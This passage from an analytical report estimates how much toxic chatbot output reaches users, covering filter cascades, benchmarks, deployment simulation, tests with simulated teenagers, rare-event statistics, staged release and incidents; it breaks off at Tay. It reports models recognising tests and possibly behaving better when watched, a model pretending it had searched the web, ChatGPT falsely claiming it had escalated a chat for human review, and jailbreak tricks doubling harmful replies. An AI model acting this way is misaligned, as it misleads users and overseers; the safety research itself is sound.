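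Making one filter more accurate may not improve a combination of filters. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the miss rate of the rule set alone fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that the old rules and a group of three judges had together let through.

The output filter is a second layer after safety fine-tuning, so it has to catch the toxic replies that the model still writes, which may be the least obvious ones. A filter that catches 95% of insults in a public test set could therefore catch a smaller share of a well-trained model's toxic replies.

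False positives accumulate too. If either of two filters can block a reply and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless text, together they could block up to 2%. Many companies avoid this with a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious text to a better one, which decides whether to block it. For self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the relevant text and Safety Reasoner to review it. At Google, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only 8% of cases, made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

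In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute checks every reply and passes only the ones it flags to a better filter, so the second filter can't catch toxic replies that the first one missed. If each filter independently misses 5% of the toxic replies it checks, the cascade misses almost 10%. Developers therefore set the first filter's threshold low, although it then flags a lot of harmless text.

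### Implied hatred, dialects and languages

Filters tend to miss implied hatred, such as "How brave of her to apply", more often than open abuse. Coalson and colleagues saw the same gap when they filtered training data with a classifier. Recent comparisons of output filters give one score for all kinds of unsafe text, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap remains.

Dialect and slang can also cause a filter to flag harmless text, as with the reclaimed slurs in SLAyiNG and the sentences about transgender people in the audit of pretraining filters and guardrails. A filter with this bias might block a reply that uses a queer user's own slang. A low average false positive rate can hide the bias, because a group that makes up 1% of users hardly affects the average, even if the filter wrongly blocks replies to that group ten times as often as replies to other users.

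Results for other languages vary widely between filters. In the comparison above, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard lost less than two points outside English, while Llama Guard 4 lost eight. On users' prompts, Llama Guard 4 fell from 75.8 to 56.3. But French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese all have large amounts of text online, so the filters may score lower in less-used languages.

OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives some indirect evidence about these languages. On a general knowledge test, the larger model answered 84.4% of questions correctly in French, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The test didn't involve judging harmful text, but a model that understands Yoruba less well is also likely to misread insults in it.

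### Harm that depends on the conversation

A filter that receives only the reply can't detect harm that depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, I think it would" is harmless unless the user has just asked whether hurting himself would bring relief. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks of prompts and replies with a classifier that judges each reply together with its prompt. In adversarial tests about weapons, the rate of serious failures fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the new classifier needed about 50% more computing.

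Harassment can also build up over many messages. If ten replies in a row each score 0.5, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks none of them, although the user has faced continual contempt. The filter would need to consider the whole conversation, and long texts create difficulties of their own. A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score of the text = sum of the token scores / number of tokens

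A probe that averages token scores can miss abuse in a long conversation. Suppose 20 abusive tokens score +4 each and all others score −1. In a 40-token message, the average is +1.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a 2,000-token conversation, the same abuse gives an average of −0.95 and passes. Kramár and colleagues reduced this dilution with probes that use the highest scores in a text or in short stretches of it, but they describe conversations with several turns as a problem they have not fully solved. Their probes check prompts for cyberattacks, so the size of the effect for harassment is unknown.

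*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models could produce harmful text that no efficient external filter can distinguish from harmless text. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles cannot be solved quickly, and it applies to harm that is difficult to judge but not to open abuse.

### Computing costs and false refusals

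Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of filtering. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and prohibited content. They target dangerous knowledge, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than toxicity.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based its estimate of computing costs on the lengths of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges with Claude.

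The 2026 successor is a cascade in which a probe checks all traffic, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier reviews whatever the first probe flags. Anthropic puts the additional computing at about 1%, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' other figures. The original system added 23.7%. Judging replies together with prompts multiplied that by about 1.5, and the cascade then cut the result by a factor of 40, to roughly 0.9%.

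Anthropic also reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe this figure as the share of traffic flagged in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers run on real conversations without blocking them. Either way, that is about 500 wrongful refusals per million requests, compared with an additional 3,800 for the first version.

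False refusals would probably be harder to keep this low with a toxicity filter. Few ordinary conversations come close to discussing the details of a nerve agent, but insults and threats appear in novels, song lyrics, court reports and accounts of family quarrels. Filters that reason about each case may handle such texts better, but they use more computing power. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches.

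## How much toxic output reaches users today?

The closest available answer is a forecast for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that, before any output filtering, about 86 of every million ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time, would break its rules on harassment. Other published failure rates are far higher, some above 50%, because testers chose the prompts for their difficulty or danger.

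### Developers' scores on hard prompts

OpenAI used to rely on a standard set of test prompts for each kind of forbidden content. Its models eventually scored so close to the maximum that the prompts could hardly distinguish a better model from a worse one, a problem researchers call saturation. The company therefore introduced harder tests called Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes them as conversations that resemble real use, in several languages and with many turns. A language model grades the replies.

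OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The usual score is the share of conversations in which the model's final reply follows the company's policy. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also counts forbidden actions, because the model can now do things like send messages through other services. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the company's safety tests. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later that month, scored about as well as their predecessors.

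OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of ChatGPT, gives an idea of the usual level of toxic output. The table shows the share of acceptable replies. The hate test also covers harassment because OpenAI has merged the two.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
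| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

In the last row, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes and tries to draw out bad replies, and every reply counts. Sol did significantly worse than the older model on this test and on sexual content. The other differences between the two could be due to chance. OpenAI ran the first four tests, like its other benchmarks, without its outer safeguards, one of which is meant to keep graphic erotic text from users.

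Some of these tests may be very small. All the hate scores in the table could have come from a test with as few as 57 conversations, and in a test that size a single bad reply would change the score by almost two percentage points.

Scores from different cards also can't be compared reliably. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate in its original card but 100% in the August comparison. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and that it may test later versions of the older models. Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant's original score with Sol's August score would suggest a large improvement, but the August table shows a slight decline.

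Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt, using clearly harmful requests on 16 subjects. OpenAI's test conversations are often ambiguous, and its hate test covers only one subject. Each company also applies its own rules, so the figures can't show whose chatbot is more abusive.

### From hard prompts to ordinary conversations

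A score on hard prompts isn't a rate in ordinary use because it leaves out how common such prompts are:

rate in ordinary use = share of hard prompts × failure rate on hard prompts + share of other prompts × failure rate on other prompts

The benchmark measures only the failure rate on hard prompts. To estimate the overall rate, a developer needs a fair sample of real conversations.

OpenAI now uses a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate how often a model gives forbidden replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It removed the last reply from each conversation, had Sol write a new one, and had an automatic grader check the result. Per 100,000 replies, it estimated 8.6 harassment violations, about 70 cases of forbidden sexual content, and about 20 forbidden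 replies about mental health.

The two kinds of measurement gave very different rates for harassment. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the benchmark that OpenAI published with that model. The simulation found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and Sol, so the failure rate on the benchmark's hard prompts was roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate in ordinary use. If one in 2,000 ChatGPT replies answered a prompt that hard, those replies alone would account for all of the estimated harassment violations.

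Hard prompts are also poor at predicting whether unwanted behaviour will become more or less common. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then compared them with real use after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the results for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Simulating deployment predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a method that used hard prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

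The August update may be another example. The share of bad replies in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, but OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the new model on real users. The company said it would investigate why the results differed. The simulated test may have made a small problem look larger, or the trial with real users may have been too small to detect it.

The forecast has weaknesses too. Only the last reply comes from the new model, so the simulation can't show how a quarrel would develop if Sol had written every reply. It leaves out conversations with images, and users who don't share their data may behave differently from those who do.

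The grader's mistakes matter more because the behaviour is so rare. If it wrongly flagged 5 of every 100,000 harmless replies, more than half of the 8.6 violations would be false alarms. The grader may also miss veiled insults, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's real record, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. But the same kind of automatic labelling produced both numbers, so this check can't reveal mistakes the grader makes consistently.

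These violations also don't correspond exactly to toxic output. A sexual reply can break OpenAI's rules without being abusive, for example if an adult asked for an explicit story. A harassing reply may be a cruel message that the user requested about somebody else, like the note to the neighbours, which is toxic even though the user who first reads it isn't the target.

Still, the order of magnitude is plausible. The 2023 study of everyday exchanges with ChatGPT found a rate of 25 toxic replies per 100,000, though the model was older and the definition of toxicity was different.

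A low rate can still mean many toxic replies. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If each received ten replies a week, all from a model with Sol's estimated rate, about 860,000 replies a week would break the harassment rules. A filter that missed a fifth of them would let 172,000 through. The ten replies and the filter's miss rate are assumptions, so these totals are only illustrative.

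### Outside tests with simulated teenagers

In autumn 2026, two organisations published tests of ChatGPT that used accounts or characters representing children. Both found much higher failure rates than OpenAI had forecast, but they tested dangerous subjects and counted different things as failures.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI announced on 18 August. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that the testers used more than 4,000 prompts in total. They ran one round in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch.

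ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But after the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers considered a referral necessary. The Institute requires a score of at least 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

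Most of these failures aren't toxic output. A sympathetic reply that doesn't mention a helpline can leave a suicidal teenager without help, but it doesn't insult them or encourage self-harm. OpenAI's own results look much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on hard self-harm prompts judged by OpenAI's standards for teenagers. The gap may exist because OpenAI's test checks whether a reply breaks the rules, while the Institute also checked whether it did enough to help.

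The Institute also tested parts of the product outside the model itself. Parents are supposed to receive an alert when a child whose account is linked to theirs has a conversation that suggests serious danger. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who enters a false birth date may therefore get none of the extra protection.

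OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. This objection might explain some of the missing alerts, if the system needs a longer account history before sending one. It is a weaker defense of the missed referrals, because a user in crisis needs a good reply regardless of account history.

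Some of the changes that the testers attribute to the teenage version could come from new models instead. OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models on 6 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The comparison before and after the launch is therefore less conclusive than the Institute suggests by calling the launch a natural experiment.

The highest figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. In its November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*, CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful. With simple tricks to get around the safeguards, the share rose to 82%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a farewell letter written for a supposed 13-year-old and replies that recommended ways to self-harm. These replies clearly encourage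 or assist self-harm. Others gave advice on drugs that cause vomiting, which is dangerous but is a different category from abuse.

Newsroom America doesn't report how many prompts CCDH used or how it graded the replies, so the 41% is hard to interpret. An earlier CCDH test, reported in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, is easier to assess. The researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. They sent every prompt 20 times through the API, the interface that software developers use, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

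The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model fails on it, but not how it would answer the questions other teenagers ask. The API also bypasses some of ChatGPT's protections, such as its system prompt and settings for teenagers. The 2026 test examined parental alerts, so at least part of it must have used ChatGPT itself, which makes it more relevant to what children see.

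CCDH also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. According to a news article by Quinn, it sent each model 120 prompts and judged 63 of GPT-5's replies and 52 of GPT-4o's harmful. CCDH accused OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. But the test is weak evidence that GPT-5, the newer model, was worse. If both models were equally likely to give harmful replies, and the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six.

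### Comparing the evidence

The table shows how much the failure rate depends on the prompts and on what counts as a failure.

| Test | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hate benchmark | Conversations that earlier models handled badly | The final reply breaks OpenAI's policy | 1.8% |
| OpenAI, deployment simulation | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | The new reply breaks the harassment policy | 0.0086% |
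| Youth AI Safety Institute | Teenagers' conversations about mental health, written by testers | ChatGPT misses a necessary crisis referral | More than 25% |
| CCDH, 2026 | Messages from simulated children | CCDH judges the reply harmful | 41% |

(The two OpenAI rows are for GPT-5.6 Sol, in its August and July versions.)

OpenAI's benchmarks help compare models under the same conditions and find weaknesses before launch. They can't measure how often users encounter those weaknesses, and outsiders can't check most of the work because the conversations are private.

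Outside tests of the finished product cover safeguards that the company's model scores omit, including filters, parental alerts and age estimation. If an ordinary account receives a farewell letter for a child, those safeguards have together failed at least once, and a failure that severe is worth knowing about even without a rate. But testers choose the prompts, so a tester who sent only the worst ones could find a very high failure rate in a chatbot that rarely fails in ordinary use.

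Real conversations are the best source for estimating how often toxic output reaches users, but an average over all users can hide harm to a few. Suppose one reply in 1,000 goes to someone in a crisis, and 5% of those replies encourage self-harm. That is only 5 per 100,000 replies overall, less than the forecast for harassment, but people in a crisis would face a serious risk. A low average in real conversations and a high failure rate in an outside test can therefore both be correct.

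Outsiders may be able to estimate rates without a company's private data. OpenAI repeated its simulation with WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the results predicted real failure rates surprisingly well. An independent group could use the same method on models from several companies, with one definition and one grader. The method would still miss changes in what people ask since the collection began, and it would test the model without the product's filters unless the group had access to them.

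All the organisations have their own interests. OpenAI grades its own models. The Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, although it says it controls its own results. CCDH says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI over children's safety. These interests are a good reason to want prompts and grading rules that others can check, though they don't show that any figure is wrong.

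### The missing rate

No one regularly publishes the number of toxic replies per million that reach users, with a stated definition and a margin of error. The publisher would have to count replies after filtering, keep the same definition long enough to show a trend, and report encouragement of self-harm separately from insults. A separate rate for teenagers would also help, since they make up only part of the total.

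OpenAI's forecast comes close to measuring how much toxic output reaches users. The company already samples real conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how it can repeat the same measurement after release to check a prediction. But the forecast covers replies before filtering, and OpenAI has not yet turned it into a regular series. The sections on forbidden content in its August and September cards give benchmark scores but no new forecast. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method since.

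Social media companies have published figures of this kind for years. Facebook began reporting the prevalence of hate speech in 2020, when it estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. In 2021, YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules. Both companies have people review a sample of what users watched or read, so the estimates exclude material removed before anyone saw it.

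Those figures equal about 1,000 to 1,800 views per million, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 86 harassing replies per million. The difference doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer, because the companies use different rules and one hateful post can collect thousands of views, while a chatbot's reply usually has a single reader. YouTube's figure also covers every kind of violation, not only abuse.

Social media companies also choose their own definitions and reviewers, so a similar figure for chatbots would need outside checks. But even an imperfect series would let outsiders compare the months before and after a rushed launch to see whether users received more toxic output, which they can't do without one.

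## What does a shorter testing period fail to find?

A shorter testing period is most likely to miss rare failures and those that develop over long use. It also leaves less time to fix the faults testers find. Developers can make up some of the lost time by running more tests at once, and they can limit the damage after launch by releasing a model gradually.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a model n times and finds no toxic reply. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean result is

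P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion messages. The true rate may be much lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that.

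The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a rare failure. A developer needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. With 10,000 tests, the chance is 1%.

Even at the harassment rate OpenAI estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have a 42% chance of finding no violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled this rate, OpenAI would need about 270,000 conversations with each version (at the usual 5% significance level).

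Many real test sets are weaker than their size suggests because the individual tests aren't independent. If a model either always or never fails on a given prompt, 10,000 clean replies to 100 prompts count as only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. Grading errors can also raise the bound. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean, independent tests rises from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000.

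*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that safety training makes toxic replies rare but doesn't eliminate them, so failures that are almost impossible to observe in testing can still occur regularly among millions of users.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling takes too much computing for events that occur at rates of roughly one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer tests.

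Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing each request only once can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful reply. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74.0% led to at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

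The grader may have flagged some of these replies by mistake. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one apparent failure for 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the grader usually made errors less often than that.

To avoid writing 10,000 replies per request, Angell and colleagues steered the model's internal activity so that harmful replies became more common, then corrected for the change:

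estimated failure rate = average of [ harmful × P(reply, original model) / P(reply, steered model) ]

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular hateful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Without steering, 500 replies would have only a 5% chance of containing one such failure. However, rewording a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones.

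Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast what would happen with many more queries. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model's reply would show the unwanted behaviour, and converted it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score of the worst query turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

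score of the worst of n queries ≈ a + b × log n

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. The line then predicts 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. Overall, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

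Jones and colleagues extrapolated only to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, always of the same kind, and they didn't test for toxic output. A developer can use a forecast that is accurate within a factor of ten to predict that a failure will appear after launch, but not to tell whether a hurried update has doubled the rate of abuse.

Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers stored conversations, works for more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and acted as if it had done a search. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model,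 largely because many rates hardly changed. The method also can't reliably find very rare failures with a limited sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it.

### Tests that take calendar time

More computing power can shorten any test that consists of separate prompts. If each reply takes ten seconds to write and grade, 3 million replies take almost a year one at a time, but about eight hours with 1,000 running in parallel. A company in a hurry can still run these tests, but other tests depend on people or on the results of earlier steps.

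Expert testing, for example, takes time. OpenAI works with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on replies to people in crisis. If 90 experts each read 70 conversations a day, they would need 476 working days to read 3 million. Automatic graders can handle that volume, but experts still have to define a good reply and check whether the graders score replies correctly.

Even a short testing period can include long conversations, because a simulated user can get through 200 turns in about half an hour and thousands of these conversations can run at once. But a simulation can't show how weeks of use affect a real person. An article reposted by the MIT Media Lab describes a study of heavy ChatGPT users that the lab carried out with OpenAI. Afterwards, safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Some of their colleagues thought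 the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company dropped the idea until reports of severe effects came in months later. A larger study might have settled the dispute sooner, but it would have taken longer to run.

Testing in many languages leaves less evidence for each language. If a developer spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 20 languages and finds no toxic output, each language gets 500 tests, and the upper bound on its rate of toxic output is 0.6%. A model can translate more prompts within hours, but someone who speaks the language still has to check the translations and grades.

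Fixing a fault takes the most calendar time, since developers have to find it, change something and test again. If a fix takes three days and retesting takes one, a two-week testing period has room for three rounds, while a one-week period has room for only one. Each fix also makes the earlier evidence less useful, because 10,000 clean tests of the old version set no upper bound on the new version's failure rate.

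Retesting has to cover more than the original fault. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context, it tested the change across several conversations and models. With GPT-5.5 Instant, its measure of safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also checked more than 4,000 times whether the summaries were accurate and relevant, and tested whether ordinary conversations had become worse. A company short of time could fix the fault, skip the test of ordinary conversations, and then learn from its users that the model has become worse at something else.

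### Staged release

Some faults will reach users however long the tests last, so the damage also depends on how a company releases the model. Suppose the company notices a fault after k failures. At full release the model produces r failures an hour, and fixing the fault takes L hours. The number of failures that reach users is then

failures with full release = k + rL

In a staged release, only a share s of users has the new model at first, so failures occur more slowly:

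failures with staged release = k + srL

For example, let k be 50 failures, r 100 failures an hour and L 12 hours.

| Share of users with the new model | Failures before detection | Failures during the fix | Total | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 50 | 120 | 170 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 50 | 12 | 62 | 50 hours |

Releasing to only 1% of users prevents 95% of the failures, all of which would have happened while the company was fixing the fault. The company still needs 50 failures to notice the fault, and these now take 100 times as long to accumulate.

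Release pressure might lead the company to give the model to 1% of users for only a day. In that time 24 failures occur, too few for the company to notice the problem, and it releases the model to everyone. The other 26 failures then occur within about 16 minutes and another 1,200 occur while the company fixes the problem, so the total is again 1,250. In this example, the first stage has no benefit unless it lasts at least k/(sr) hours.

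Staging a release also does little to reduce failures when the fault is hard to recognise. If the company needs 5,000 failures to notice a pattern of veiled insults, users receive 6,200 failures in a full release and 5,012 in a 1% release. At 1%, detection would take about seven months, and few companies would wait that long before widening access.

The model assumes that the first users resemble everyone else and that the company can tell new failures from old ones. The second assumption is doubtful. In OpenAI's data, the rates of many unwanted behaviours varied more during the life of a single model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the system prompt changed, so comparing rates before and after a release could be misleading. In a staged release, the company can compare users of the new and old models during the same hours, which removes much of this variation.

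### Rollback and monitoring

Rollback means returning users to the previous version of a model, which the company has kept. It shortens L because nobody has to understand the fault first. If a rollback takes one hour in the example above, a full release delivers 150 failures instead of 1,250, and a 1% release delivers 51. Staging therefore matters less when rollback is fast. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o whose fault it had not caught before launch. But a rollback also restores any faults the old version had, and it can't undo replies that people have already read.

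Monitoring determines k, the number of failures before the company notices. OpenAI has used language models to look for faults in millions of conversations in several languages. The models detected direct complaints, subtle changes in a user's tone, and some faults that users did not seem to notice.

Such a system finds only what its operators search for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were. In the exposure model, k was very large, and neither a staged release nor a fast rollback would have helped much.

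### Human review after release

Most human review that OpenAI has described deals with dangerous users. When its systems detect someone planning to harm others, a small team trained in the company's rules reads the conversation and can ban the account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but didn't break them down. That total doesn't measure how often the model itself wrote something abusive.

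The review team also seems too small for its task. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. If, for example, a classifier flags one in 100,000 of a billion daily messages, 10,000 would need review every day. Twenty people who each read 200 a day would get through 4,000, so the backlog would grow by 6,000 a day. The company could raise the classifier's threshold or have people read only the most serious cases, but either way more toxic replies would go unread.

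Human review is too slow to stop a reply, because users usually read it within seconds. It is more useful for checking the automatic graders and recognising new kinds of fault. A random sample of a few thousand conversations may be more useful for this than a long queue of alarming ones, but someone has to read those private conversations. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information.

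Users can't always tell whether a person will see their complaint. Fortune (2025) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a user named Brooks that it had submitted the exchange for human review as a serious incident. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to submit such reports. A user who believes such a claim has little reason to look for the real reporting form, so the company may take longer to learn of the fault.

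### Open-weight models

A developer can't roll back an open-weight model because the copies are on other people's computers. It can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but existing copies keep working. When Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, for example, it stopped new downloads from that site, but people who already had copies could still use them.

The failures then continue until people stop using the faulty version. Suppose it produces 100 failures an hour across all copies, and half of the remaining use ends every 90 days. The number of failures after detection is

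r × 90 days / log 2 = 100 × 2,160 hours / 0.693 ≈ 312,000

The figure was 1,200 with the 12-hour fix in the earlier example. The developer may also never learn about most of these failures, because it doesn't see the conversations. It can still stage the release by offering the model on its own servers first, but once the parameters are public, it can no longer limit who uses them.

Anyone can examine an open-weight model, including with methods that need access to its internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did. Outsiders may therefore find faults that the developer missed, though only after the model is in use.

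### Real use as a test

Some developers and researchers would object that a longer testing period isn't always safer, because real use reveals failures that no laboratory test would. For example, if a service handles a billion messages a day, releasing a model to 1% of users produces 10 million messages a day. A one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times on the first day, compared with about three times in 3 million laboratory tests.

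Real users also behave in ways that testers don't think of, and models can often recognise a test. In OpenAI's study, a copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more weeks of the same tests won't reveal how it behaves with users.

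Developers can get some of the benefit of real use without releasing anything. OpenAI found that simulating GPT-5.1's deployment with stored conversations would have revealed the calculator problem before launch. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier use or from small beta tests. Stored conversations are less helpful for a company's first chatbot or a new feature, which nobody has used yet. In those cases, an early release to a small group may well reveal faults sooner than more laboratory tests would.

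This argument supports early release only if it is limited. In the exposure model, the company learns about the fault from the first k failures. The rL failures that follow a full release add harm and probably little new information. A company might reasonably offer an untested model only to adults who have agreed to try it and are not in crisis. But faults that mainly affect teenagers or people in crisis would then remain hidden until the full release, unless the company had looked for them beforehand.

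## What do known incidents show about haste?

Of four widely reported chatbot incidents, only the one involving Microsoft's Bing Chat has substantial evidence that haste was a cause, and the best of that evidence comes from anonymous sources. The other three are Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and the antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Each has an explanation that doesn't involve haste.

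Haste counts as a cause of an incident only if the company shortened or skipped a step to launch sooner and the full step would probably have revealed or fixed the fault. A company can rush a launch and fail for an unrelated reason, or take plenty of time and still not think of the right test.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay learned from its conversations, and within hours users got it to post racist and sexist messages. It also denied the Holocaust in reply to one question. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

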